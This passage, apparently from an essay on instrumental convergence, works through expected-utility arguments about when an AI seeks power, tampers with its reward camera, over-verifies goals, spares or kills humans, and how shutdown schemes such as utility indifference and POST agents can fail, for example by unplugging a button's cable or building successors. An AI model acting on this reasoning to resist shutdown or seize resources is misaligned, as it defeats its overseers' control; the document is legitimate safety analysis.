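Tarsney also considers an agent that must risk a bad outcome to reach a stronger position. Let u₀ be the expected utility of staying in the weaker position, u₁ that of the stronger position, and u₋ that of failure. If the chance of failure is p, the attempt is worth making when

(1 − p) × u₁ + p × u₋ > u₀.

Rearranging gives u₁ − u₀ > p × (u₁ − u₋), and so

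p < (u₁ − u₀) / (u₁ − u₋).

The numerator is the utility the agent gains by succeeding, and the denominator is the difference in utility between success and failure. The formula gives the same answer on any utility scale because changing the scale multiplies both by the same number.

| Weaker position | Stronger position | Failure | Highest acceptable risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 0.901 | 0 | about 0.0011 |
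| 0.900 | 0.901 | 0.800 | about 0.0099 |
| 0.900 | 0.990 | 0 | about 0.091 |
| 0.100 | 0.901 | 0 | about 0.89 |

In the first row, a theorem-proving program with a 90 percent chance of success could raise that chance by a tenth of a percentage point, but a failed attempt would reduce it to zero. The program should try only if the risk of failure is below about 1 in 900. If the probability gain is one billionth, the limit is about 1 in 900 million. A maximizer will act on tiny gains only when the risks are comparably tiny, and few plans for seizing a data center are that safe.

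In the second row, a failed attempt only cuts the chance of a proof to 80 percent, so the program can accept a risk about nine times as high. The last row describes an agent with poor prospects, which would accept an 89 percent chance of failure for the same stronger position. Tarsney makes the general point that an agent with very little power may accept large risks for a chance at absolute power. An agent that is already likely to succeed has much less reason to gamble, even if it is just as intelligent.

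### What survives random desires

Gallow also assumes we know nothing about what a superintelligent agent, named Sia, wants, but models that ignorance differently. Each way the entire history of the world might go gets a random score for how much Sia likes it. The scores all have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it. They are also independent, so learning how much Sia likes one history doesn't help us predict how much it likes another. Given any two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. With n options, Gallow proves that each has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being the one Sia most prefers, which is 12.5 percent when there are four.

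The options need not all be equally likely to come out on top, however, and Gallow finds three biases.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose an option that leaves less to chance. The expected utility of an option that could lead to many different histories is an average of many random scores, and such averages tend to fall near the middle. A more predictable option is therefore more often the best available, and also more often the worst. In an illustration with three options, Gallow puts the chances of being chosen at about 38, 33 and 29 percent, from most to least predictable. This bias gives little support to Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. It may even count against self-improvement, because Sia may not be able to predict what it would do after increasing its own intelligence.

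Sia is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them, at least in simple cases. Suppose that Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or adopt new desires that will certainly make it choose A. Even if Sia cares about what its desires are, keeping them lets it choose the better of two histories, while changing them leads to only one. If the scores of all three histories come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

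The third bias is toward choices that lead to more choices. Suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one per day, and taking a prize ends the game. Sia takes the first prize only if it likes that prize best, so it waits with probability 9/10. But this isn't a bias toward staying alive. Suppose instead that Sia can end the game safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and surviving a round brings the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so Gallow concludes that a Sia that sticks to one plan from the start is much more likely to play than to stop.

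Gallow accepts that these biases are "grains of truth" in Bostrom's thesis but thinks the thesis is mostly false. A bias toward an action may also be far too weak to make that action likely. People asked to name a number between one and a billion favor round numbers, but they probably won't name 500,000,000.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author raise a separate objection to one of these three findings, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They may be right about rationality in general, but a maximizer deciding whether to change its goal scores both options by its current goal. If abandoning that goal would make the outcomes it now wants less likely, it keeps the goal.

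### Replies to Gallow

A commenter on a 2023 online draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* raised the most important objection. Gallow's result that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two options also holds when the options are complete plans, but it doesn't settle whether the best plans tend to *begin* in the same way. The commenter imagined a world that Sia can alter in a million small steps. It can make a million small edits, or spend one step improving its technology and then make 999,999 edits that are each ten times as large. Any one plan of the first kind is as likely to beat any one plan of the second kind as to lose to it, yet nearly all the best plans could start by improving the technology.

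The objection is logically sound, and the game with ten prizes already illustrates it. In that game, Sia is equally likely to prefer either prize in any pair, yet its best plan begins with waiting nine times out of ten. Gallow replied that two biases have opposite effects in the commenter's world. More plans begin by seeking power, which makes Sia more likely to start that way, but those plans leave more to chance, which makes it less likely to. Gallow had "no idea" which bias would be stronger. The commenter then proposed a version with no uncertainty and the same number of actions either way, so that neither bias would apply and the advantage of larger edits would remain.

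Other commenters objected to Gallow's assumption that Sia's scores for different histories are independent. An agent will usually value nearly identical histories similarly, but under this assumption, an agent that loves a world with a thousand paperclips might just as easily hate one with a thousand and one. Tarsney deliberately avoids assuming independence.

Gallow and Tarsney differ more deeply over what an agent can care about. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, which they can reach by different routes. Gallow lets Sia also care about which action it takes, so no history that follows from one action can follow from another. One option can then never offer everything another does, so the two rankings that require this never apply. Tarsney's less demanding ranking, which swaps outcomes before comparing, can still apply, but it only makes the higher-ranked position more likely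 to be chosen and doesn't guarantee a positive margin. Gallow argues that we shouldn't rule out in advance that an AI calculating digits of pi might simply prefer not to take a break to repurpose humanity's atoms. Tarsney agrees that an aversion to seeking power would remove the guarantee of a positive margin, but argues that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents might still be more likely than not to choose power.

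Thorstad questions whether counting possible goals can tell us much about real agents. The main target is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states that carry rewards, and shutdown is a single state that it can never leave. At least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favor entering a room with several states as favor shutdown. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and can never leave. The theorem then implies that at least as many shuffles favor entering Dreamland as favor entering the room. Either we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, in which case the number of states was a poor guide to its choice.

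Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A person with those values swapped is possible, but Thorstad could not easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways of shuffling the values, most of which favor crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to be a criminal. Training might similarly make some goals far more likely than others. As evidence, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused because this would cause unnecessary harm. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a powerful agent would do, but it shows that a model can weigh other values against the one it was told to pursue.

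Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and leaves open how likely an agent with random goals is to seek power when its chance of success is small and failure would leave it worse off. Tarsney adds that the exact probability may not matter much to someone worried about catastrophe, since even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be "more than enough to worry about".

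## Very small gains, limited goals and very small costs

A maximizer keeps acquiring resources as long as getting more increases its expected utility. One obvious way to make it stop is to give it a goal it can finish. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more steel, but one whose goal is to make exactly a million should have no use for steel once it has made them.

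### A million paperclips

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* explains why the second machine may carry on anyway. Bostrom argues that a reasonable AI "never assigns exactly zero probability" to having failed, because it may have miscounted or its memory of making the paperclips may be false. Like Bostrom's agent that kept rechecking its 32 paperclips, it therefore does slightly better by counting again than by halting. More sensors, computers and energy would let it count more carefully, so it acquires them at our expense. Bostrom calls this "infrastructure profusion".

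Suppose success has utility 1 and failure 0, and the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that its count is wrong. A recount would catch half of all possible mistakes, which the AI would then fix. Compared with halting, the recount raises expected utility by 0.0000005. A second recount that catches half of the remaining mistakes adds 0.00000025, and each further recount adds half as much as the one before. The gain never reaches zero, but all the recounts together can't add more than one in a million, the initial probability of error.

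A recount is useful to the AI only because the AI can act on the result. Its goal is about how many paperclips there are, not how sure it is of the number, so it would gain nothing by counting if it could no longer make or remove any.

The argument also compares recounting the paperclips only with halting. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes an AI that wants ten paperclips and for which becoming more certain that it has them is always better than doing nothing. Plans that serve the AI's other goals might still be better than either option. Bostrom allows for this by making an exception for AIs whose final goal penalizes strategies with very wide effects on the world.

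*Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals, and the over-verification problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers why people don't behave like this. Most of us have several aims, and time spent rechecking one can't be spent on the others. But an agent with several aims will still turn to rechecking if it can finish all of them. The essay gives the example of an AI that wants an Armani suit, a Prada bag and a Rolex watch. Once it has all three, it has nothing left to do except check that they aren't fakes.

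### Guarding a camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where software learns which actions earn it a numerical reward. Cohen and Hutter explain the problem with a thought experiment in an article that The Decoder republished. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. The agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as a reward.

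The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well. Its reward may follow the number on the box, or it may follow the number that the camera sees. The agent can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the box. The reward matches the paper, so from then on the agent tries to maximize what the camera sees, and the best possible future is one in which the camera sees a 1 forever.

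The reward can't exceed 1, so this goal is limited, like the goal of making a million paperclips. Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent could still always use more energy to reduce the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans would damage the camera. They conclude that we would have to compete with the agent for every joule on Earth and would lose.

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen counts six assumptions behind the conclusion. Among other things, the agent must have no strong built-in convictions about which hypothesis is true, be able to run its experiment without risking much reward, and plan over the long term. Cohen and Hutter suggest that governments might ban agents that do such planning with extensive computation around humans. The 2022 paper discusses possible remedies and the drawbacks of each, including "myopia", which means making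 an agent care only about the near future.

If more energy can *always* protect the camera, then it always has an instrumental advantage. But getting the next joule is a net gain only if doing so puts the camera in less danger than the joule removes. An agent that had already defeated all opposition might meet this condition for a very long time. For an agent that still had to fight for the joule, the fight could be the biggest threat to the camera.

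### Ceilings, deadlines and distances

Capping an agent's utility doesn't reduce its marginal gains to zero, but it does guarantee that they eventually become very small, and so easier to outweigh.

Gallow's milk-delivering agent, which wants to bring a quart of milk as soon as possible, won't delay the delivery to gather resources. But *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals, and the over-verification problem* points out that it might gather them afterwards, turning the Earth into computers to confirm that it had delivered the milk. A deadline does more to prevent this, because if the goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, the agent has either succeeded or failed when the time is up, and nothing it does later can change that.

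This is true if the agent is certain that the ten minutes are up, but a reasonable agent would have some doubt about its clock as well as its count. Suppose it sees a one-in-a-billion chance that there is still time, and an independent one-in-a-million chance that the milk never arrived. Checking could then still help, with a probability of at most one in a million billion. The deadline therefore leaves a tiny expected gain from checking, and stopping is the better choice only if checking has a cost that outweighs this gain, as almost any real action does.

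Limiting a goal to one region of space restrains an agent less, since Bostrom's agent that cares only about its home planet still has uses for distant resources. Bostrom adds that the cost of getting more would keep falling, so the agent might keep acquiring them indefinitely even though each addition helped much less than the one before.

Yudkowsky doubts that AIs would have limited goals unless someone deliberately built them in. He argues that a utility function covering an AI's whole model of the world is simpler than one with an extra component that limits it in space, time and effort, so training is more likely to produce the unlimited kind. He offers no measurements to support this.

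Discounting, or giving less weight to later results, seems to be another limit. Bostrom replies that the discount shrinks future costs as well as future benefits, but this works only if the two arrive at about the same time. Suppose that launching a probe costs 2, that it brings back resources worth 3 ten years later, and that the agent discounts by 5 percent a year. At the time of launch, the resources are worth 3 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 1.8, which is less than the cost. Postponing the launch doesn't help, because the same comparison holds at any launch date. Bostrom allows for a "constant factor" of this kind in one footnote, and notes in another that a very high discount rate would strongly discourage investment in technology.

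That other footnote also lists reasons why even an agent with no rivals might not acquire a useful technology. For example, the agent might be unsure of its own stability, as a world government might be, and avoid inventions that would make rebellion easier. In such cases acquiring the technology is itself dangerous, and this is the limit that matters most for a maximizer with a long-term goal.

### Nine units, but not ten

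The Forum essay applies this to an AI that must make exactly ten million paperclips *every year*. Taking over the Earth to check the count would slightly improve its chances of meeting this year's target, but it might also provoke human resistance, trigger a geological disaster or anger a Creator, if there is one. Any of these could stop production next year. According to the essay, each is unlikely but still more probable than a miscount that has survived thousands of recounts.

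A numerical example shows where such an agent stops. Suppose its chance of failure is 0.001, each extra unit of resources halves this risk, and each acquisition adds a new risk of 0.000001. The figures below are in millionths. Adding the two risks is accurate enough because both are so small.

| Units acquired | What remains of the original risk | New risk from acquiring | Total chance of failure |
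|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 500 | 1 | 501 |
| 5 | 31.250 | 5 | 36.250 |
| 8 | 3.906 | 8 | 11.906 |
| 9 | 1.953 | 9 | 10.953 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 10 | 10.977 |

The ninth unit removes 1.953 millionths of risk and acquiring it adds 1 millionth, so the agent takes it. The tenth removes 0.977 millionths, about 23 billionths less than acquiring it adds, so the agent declines it. The agent would still accept the tenth unit if someone handed it over safely, because the unit itself reduces risk.

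How many units the agent takes depends on the risk each one adds and on how quickly the benefits shrink. If each unit added a risk of one in a billion, the agent would take 19, only ten more than if each added one in a million. The difference is this small because every unit halves what is left to gain. It is much larger when benefits shrink more slowly. If n units divide the original risk by n + 1 instead of halving it n times, the agent stops at 31 units when each adds a risk of one in a million, and at 999 when each adds one in a billion.

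Even if an agent has a point at which it stops acquiring resources, that may not be reassuring, because the harm depends on how large each unit is. An agent that stops at nine units is a nuisance if a unit is a warehouse, but if a unit is a continent, it would take every continent before reaching its stopping point.

The example also assumes that every unit carries its own risk. That assumption fails for Bostrom's self-reproducing probe, which the agent launches once and which then keeps collecting resources. If the launch carries a single risk of one in a million and the probe can bring in any number of units, the agent gives up one millionth to remove nearly all of the original thousand millionths. After the launch, each further unit adds no risk, so the agent has no reason to call the probe back. Whether a maximizer stops therefore depends less on how small its gains become than on whether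 each further gain requires giving something up.

### A hole in the shell

Harm to something the agent cares about can outweigh a tiny gain, just as a risk can. Suppose the tenth unit were a farmer's field that the agent could take without any risk, gaining 0.977 millionths. If the agent cared about the farmer just enough to value leaving the field alone at one millionth, it would not take the field.

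Yudkowsky's thread about sunlight is a test of this reasoning. In it, a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell, which captures all of the Sun's light. Earth takes up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky as seen from the Sun, so leaving a hole for our sunlight would reduce the energy the AI collects by that fraction. Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. The same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he will not send you that much just because he can afford it.

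This argument is narrow but sound. An AI that leaves a hole for sunlight to reach Earth has slightly less energy for everything else it wants, so it leaves one only if it wants something that the hole provides. The loss is small for an AI with vast resources, but that doesn't give it a reason to accept the loss. Yudkowsky is equally sceptical that we could buy the sunlight. Arnault might enjoy a cookie, but he would pay you $77 for one only if nobody sold it for less, and a superintelligence could probably make better use of the sunlight than we could.

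Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares makes the same point about living things in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). An AI can take both the energy in the Sun and the much smaller amount in Earth's plants and animals. If it is indifferent to the plants and animals, it harvests them whenever that yields more energy than it uses.

Yudkowsky himself writes that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and that the outcome depends almost entirely on that condition. If an AI wanted to keep us alive, it would hardly matter that the solar system is large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity would need about 800 gigawatts, far less than the sunlight that falls on Earth.

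Suppose an AI's utility is proportional to the energy it collects, on a scale where the Sun's entire output is worth 1. Leaving a hole that lets sunlight reach Earth would lower its utility by 0.00000000045, so the AI would leave the hole open if its concern for humans made doing so worth one billionth on the same scale.

An AI with a limited goal needs even less reason to spare Earth. Suppose the million-paperclip AI has a one-in-a-million chance of having miscounted, and doubling its energy would halve that chance. Giving up 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy would raise the chance by the same proportion, which lowers its chance of success by less than one in a million billion. With no concern for us, this AI would still take all the sunlight, as the more ambitious one would, but a reason about a million times weaker would be enough for it to spare Earth.

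### Would an AI care even that much?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this the central issue in a 2023 comment on Soares's post. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Keeping Earth livable would also slow its expansion, but probably by closer to a month than a year. When an AI gives up so little by sparing humans, he argued, "even tiny preferences one way or the other will dominate". A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano noted that people willingly spend far more than that on respecting other people's gods and treating fictional characters well.

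Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. But he mostly expected the deaths to have other causes, such as a war between AI systems in which a few days' delay could be decisive, or a weak AI that had to make threats and carry them out.

Soares replied that the post was about an AI that is truly indifferent. He also thought that making an AI care about us even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He added that the AI would have a separate reason to kill us, because people who have built one superintelligence might build another. Christiano thought that a moderately advanced civilization could make this danger negligible using less than a trillionth of its resources.

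Christiano and Soares argued at greater length in the comments on another of Soares's 2023 posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano reasoned from humans, the only intelligent minds we know. Humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, and he thought we would collectively spend more than a millionth of our resources on it. He therefore thought it would be surprising if we could be confident that AI systems would be a million times less kind than we are. He also saw no reason why evolution or training would remove so small a preference, since it would hardly disadvantage a mind that had it. In his view, the more varied and disorderly an AI's preferences are, the more likely some small part of them is kind.

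According to Christiano, Yudkowsky believes that human kindness came from a long list of accidents, such as our need to trade favors and our use of empathy to understand one another. AI systems would not share that history. Christiano answered that a long list makes kindness seem less like a fluke, because other minds would have their own lists. AI systems learn by imitating people, many of them kind, and training rewards them for appearing kind.

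He did find one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped us while we were not very clever, but developers keep training AI systems as they become more intelligent. If kindness is a serious handicap in enough of that training, the system will eventually lose it.

One species is too little evidence for a confident estimate either way. Soares accepted part of this. In his paraphrase of Christiano's case, after seeing one kind species we might start at about a 50 percent chance of kindness and argue it down to 10 percent, but hardly to 0.1 percent. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he also allows that an AI with quite different tastes from ours might still cooperate with us if human-like caring turns out to be fairly easy to instil.

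### What the concern would be for

Soares mostly objected to a different step. He thought few of the many ways to care about what weak creatures want would leave us alive and well. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'*, a 2024 collection of the exchange, reproduces his examples. An AI might devote a trillionth of its resources to granting people's wishes, and only the most careful people would survive getting their wishes. An AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences might not let the baby grow up.

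He also pointed out that an agent can care about something and still spend nothing on it, if the thing is "right near something even better". This can happen even when the agent's concern is worth much more than the sunlight. Suppose again that the AI's concern for humans is worth one billionth and the sunlight let through the hole is worth 0.45 billionths. Sparing Earth gives a net gain of 0.55 billionths. Suppose also that a small simulation of contented, human-like creatures would satisfy 90 percent of the same concern and use resources worth only 0.001 billionths. That plan gives a net gain of 0.899 billionths, so the AI builds the simulation and closes the hole.

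Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the exchange took place, expected something like this to happen. An AI's idea of kindness might be coherent at roughly human ability but stop being coherent when a much more powerful mind reflected on it and acted on it fully. The AI might then direct its kindness toward some idealized version of a human that it found more deserving than existing humans. Habryka thought his own kindness might change in a similar way, and he might end up giving no special weight to beings who happened to be alive now.

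As a more everyday example, another commenter said they loathed factory farming and would spend a large part of their own resources to end it, but would not mind a future with no chickens.

All of this depends on the AI caring about humans in general, or about human-like minds. If it cares about what the people who already exist want, the simulation has no value to it, because those people want to keep living. Christiano had defined kindness from the start as caring about whatever weak agents actually exist, and he found it odd to treat that as a narrow target. If we tried to help some creatures and they hated how we did it, most of us would try something else, and we would not need a complete philosophy of their interests to avoid killing them. He asked us to imagine the weaker species wondering, before we arrived, whether we would murder them all.

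By the end of the exchange, Soares gave somewhat more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep existing humans alive and warp them to suit its preferences, instead of killing them. He remained much more doubtful that it would treat them well.

A tiny preference could also be hostile. Wei Dai, another participant, asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness might not also have a trillionth part of enjoyment in watching its enemies suffer. He thought death might be preferable to whatever its combined desires produced. A maximizer would give a little spite as much weight as a little kindness. Christiano replied that he had set spite aside and was disputing the prediction that an AI would care so little either way that it would use us for our atoms. He thought it entirely plausible that an AI would care what happened to humans in a way that conflicts with what we want.

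## Exact ties and preferences with gaps

A net margin can also be exactly zero. A maximizer may then take the instrumental step or leave it, and we can't use the argument about tiny gains to predict which. For example, if a second computer would neither help nor hinder the theorem-proving program, the program's utility function doesn't determine whether it takes the computer.

### Breaking a tie

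An agent can settle ties at random, as Tarsney's random agents do. Over many ties, such an agent will very likely acquire something. Suppose the agent gets ten chances to take something that neither helps nor hinders its goals, and flips a fair coin each time. The chance that it takes nothing is 1 in 1,024.

Software often settles ties by order instead. A program that goes through a list of plans and replaces its current choice only when a later plan scores strictly higher will end up with whichever of the tied plans came first. A builder could also have the program do what its operators would like whenever two plans tie. This loses no expected utility, so a program that follows the rule can still be a maximizer. But the rule has no effect if one plan scores even a billionth higher.

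The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in a 1977 article. We choose when we have a reason to prefer one option, and we pick when we want one of the options but have no reason to prefer any of them, as with identical cans of soup on a shelf. Picking the left-hand can doesn't reveal a taste for left-hand cans. Similarly, a machine that keeps itself running when this makes no difference to its goal may only be picking, and we learn nothing about its goal from watching it.

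Economists who study contracts have a convention that someone who is indifferent to an offer accepts it. Suppose an employer makes a single offer to a worker who could earn 100 elsewhere. By convention, the worker accepts an offer of exactly 100. If the worker accepted only offers above 100, there would be no lowest successful offer, because the employer could always offer slightly less and still succeed. The convention gives the problem a solution, and if the worker would in fact refuse 100, an arbitrarily small raise is enough to correct the error. Similarly, if a machine were exactly indifferent to being switched off, an operator could get it to accept by offering a minute amount of something it wants. But any other equally small gain or loss would be just as decisive, including ones the operator never thought of.

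### Why accidental ties are rare

Suppose an agent ranks only two outcomes, a red prize and a blue one, and assigns each a utility between 0 and 1. Each possible agent is then a point in a square, with its utility for red on one axis and its utility for blue on the other. The agents that are exactly indifferent lie on the diagonal. If we draw the utilities from a continuous distribution, which spreads probability smoothly over the square without concentrating any on single points or lines, the chance of drawing an indifferent agent is zero, because a line has no area.

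The same reasoning works for lotteries over any number of outcomes. If option A gives outcome i with probability pᵢ, option B gives it with probability qᵢ, and the agent's utility for it is uᵢ, then

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × uᵢ.

Unless every pᵢ equals the matching qᵢ, the utilities that make this zero form a flat slice through the space of possible utilities. With three prizes, that space is a cube. An agent offered either the red prize or a coin flip between blue and green is indifferent only if its utility for red is exactly halfway between the other two. The utilities of such agents form a slice through the cube with no thickness, and so no volume. Adding more options adds more slices, but any finite number of them still has zero volume.

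Accidental near-ties are rare too. If the utilities for red and blue are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that they differ by less than one billionth is about two in a billion. The theorem-proving program's margin was one in a million because complying and resisting led to almost the same prospects, not by accident.

The zero-volume argument requires a continuous distribution, and the distribution of real goals may not be continuous. A program whose only goal is to find a proof gives the same utility to every future in which it finds one. Tarsney's conditions on random utilities also allow distributions in which ties have positive probability, which is one reason the random agents need a tie-breaking rule. Rounding can produce ties too. A program that stores its expected utilities to sixteen digits will treat two plans as equal if they differ only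 in the eighteenth.

### Ties that come from the situation

When every pᵢ equals its qᵢ, the two options lead to the same prospects, so they tie under every utility function. One such case, discussed earlier, is an agent whose favorite prize was available from both of the positions it could choose.

Tarsney's treatment of information gives another example. Under some idealizing assumptions, free information can't make an agent worse off, because the agent can ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. (The statistician I. J. Good published a similar theorem in 1966.) If no possible finding would change what the agent does, looking and not looking tie exactly. A program working on a theorem gains nothing by checking the weather in Lima, and it won't check if that takes any time it could use.

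Survival can tie with destruction in the same way. Tarsney reasons that a destroyed agent can do nothing more, so only one lottery remains open to it. An agent that survives could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. Survival is therefore never worse, and it is exactly as good when doing nothing is the agent's best plan, in which case the agent wouldn't give up anything to survive.

### Building a tie on purpose

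If a maximizer will accept being switched off when it gains nothing by resisting, perhaps we can arrange for it to gain nothing. Stuart Armstrong proposed this, under the name "utility indifference", in a 2010 technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Soares, Yudkowsky, Armstrong and Benja Fallenstein examined the idea in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*.

The agent has a shutdown button and two utility functions. U_N is its normal goal, and U_S rewards it for shutting down. The designers combine them like this:

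U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + θ(a) if somebody does

The agent's first action is a, and the compensating term is

θ(a) = E[U_N given a and no press] − E[U_S given a and a press].

Each expectation assumes that the agent acts as well as it can afterwards. Write N for the first expectation, S for the second, and p for the chance that someone presses the button. Then

EU(a) = (1 − p) × N + p × (S + N − S) = N.

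The probability p cancels out. Suppose the theorem-proving program has N = 0.9 and S = 0.3, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. Without the compensating term, leaving the button alone gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, and blocking it gives 0.9, so the program blocks it. With the term, θ = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and both plans give 0.9. The program now has no reason to block the button, to press it, or to talk its operators into or out of pressing it.

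The tie is exact, so a tiny side benefit breaks it. Suppose the button's cable is plugged into a socket that the program could use for a slightly faster network connection. Unplugging the cable raises N to 0.900000001, so the program unplugs it. The operators then have no working button, even though the program wasn't trying to avoid shutdown. If unplugging the cable wasted a moment and lowered N by a billionth, the program would leave it alone. A small penalty for touching the cable would also stop the program from unplugging it, but only if the designers had thought of the cable and made the penalty larger than the benefit.

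An error in θ causes a similar problem. If θ is too high by δ, the expected utility becomes N + p × δ, and the program gains by making a press more likely. If θ is too low, the program gains by making a press less likely. Even an error of a billionth gives a maximizer a reason to interfere.

Another problem doesn't depend on tiny errors. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024), drawing on Soares and colleagues, points out that the agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, and so has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. This follows from the formula, because S has dropped out along with p. Suppose the program has a routine that saves everyone's files before it switches off, and deleting the routine would free a little memory. Deleting it raises N by a billionth and might reduce S from 0.3 to 0. The compensating term offsets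 the whole loss in S, so the program deletes the routine.

### Gaps that survive a small improvement

A preferential gap is a lack of preference between two options that remains after a small improvement to one of them. Suppose someone is torn between a job as a translator and a job as a beekeeper, and the beekeeping job then pays one dollar more a year. Someone who was indifferent, valuing the two jobs exactly equally, would now take the beekeeping job, but most people who were torn would still be torn. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and many of them conclude that such people have a preferential gap and that the two jobs were never tied.

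One could object that the person does have a preference but doesn't know which job is better, and that extra money wouldn't do much to resolve that doubt. This is a good reply for many human decisions, but someone designing a machine only needs it to be possible for an agent to behave this way, whether or not people do.

An expected-utility maximizer cannot have preferences with gaps. Suppose an agent has no preference between B and A or between B and A+, but prefers A+ to A. If it were a maximizer, A and A+ would each have the same utility as B, so it could not prefer A+ to A. An agent with gaps therefore violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom, and no single utility function represents its preferences.

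### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes using such gaps to make agents that we can switch off. Thornley wants agents to have Preferences Only between Same-length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is an agent's whole run until it shuts down. For example, an agent that collects coins would prefer three coins in an hour to two coins in an hour, but would have no preference between two coins in an hour and either three or a thousand coins in two hours. By the reasoning about A, A+ and B above, these lacks of preference have to be gaps. Thornley's shutdown theorem assumes complete preferences, so it doesn't apply to such an agent.

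Thornley and colleagues define preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. By this definition, a maximizer that breaks ties by taking the first option on its list has a preference between tied options, at least until someone reorders the list. So a test for the right behavior must check that the agent is randomizing.

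Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that tosses a coin between short and long runs need not toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown, because agents in the real world never choose between runs whose lengths are certain. Resisting might give a 99 percent chance of a long run and a 1 percent chance of a short one, while allowing shutdown gives the reverse, so both lengths are possible under both plans. They argue that any competent agent will see its choices this way, because an agent that gave some length a probability of exactly zero could never raise that probability, whatever evidence it met. Such an agent might also accept a bet that would lose it a million dollars if its run had that length and pay nothing otherwise.

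They then argue that an agent with no preference between short and long runs will not pay to make one of them more likely. Someone who could choose between two options directly, but decides to toss a coin, would be foolish to pay to bias it. From this and some other conditions they derive what Thornley calls Neutrality. Under Neutrality, if two plans leave the same run lengths possible, and one does better at some length and no worse at any, the agent chooses that plan, however the plans affect the chances of each length.

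Suppose the theorem-proving program has a 0.5 chance of finding a proof in a short run and a 0.95 chance in a long one. Resisting shutdown would raise the chance of a long run from 10 to 90 percent, but the effort would lower the chance of a proof by one billionth at either length. A maximizer resists, because resisting raises its overall chance of a proof from 0.545 to about 0.905. A neutral program complies, because complying makes a proof more likely by one billionth at either length. This tiny difference settles the choice in the operators' favor, however much more the program could have done with a longer run.

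But the neutral program would still resist if doing so raised the chance of a proof by a billionth at one length without lowering it at the other. Thornley and colleagues therefore add an assumption they call "Resisting Shutdown is Costly": whenever the agent could resist, it could also comply in some way that is better at one possible length and no worse at the others. This is usually true, since resisting takes effort that the agent could have spent on its task, but it fails for the cable in the useful socket.

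Gaps have two advantages over a built tie. Designers don't need to calculate a compensating term exactly, because a small improvement to one of two runs of different lengths doesn't create a preference between them. The agent also still cares what happens in a short run. Under Neutrality+, the stronger form of Thornley's condition, the agent maximizes expected utility but ignores the probability distribution over lengths. It gains nothing by making short runs less likely, but if it cared about people's files, it would still have a reason to keep the routine that saves them.

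POST by itself also doesn't stop an agent from building other agents that keep running after it shuts down. A commenter defending the proposal under *Towards shutdownable agents*, an online account of later experiments, accepted this. The commenter added that exact copies of the agent would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was building, so people would probably notice.

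### Training agents to randomize

To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues have an agent go through the same small puzzle many times without being able to tell one attempt from the next. On each attempt it earns some fraction of the coins it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. They multiply that fraction by

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, i is the number of the attempt, N is how many earlier attempts had the same length, and k is the number of possible lengths. Take λ = 0.9 and two lengths. The factor on the first attempt is 1. On the second, it is about 0.95 if the agent repeats the length of the first attempt and about 1.05 if it switches. The agent can't simply alternate, because it doesn't know which attempt it is on. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as that length allows, and the paper proves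 this.

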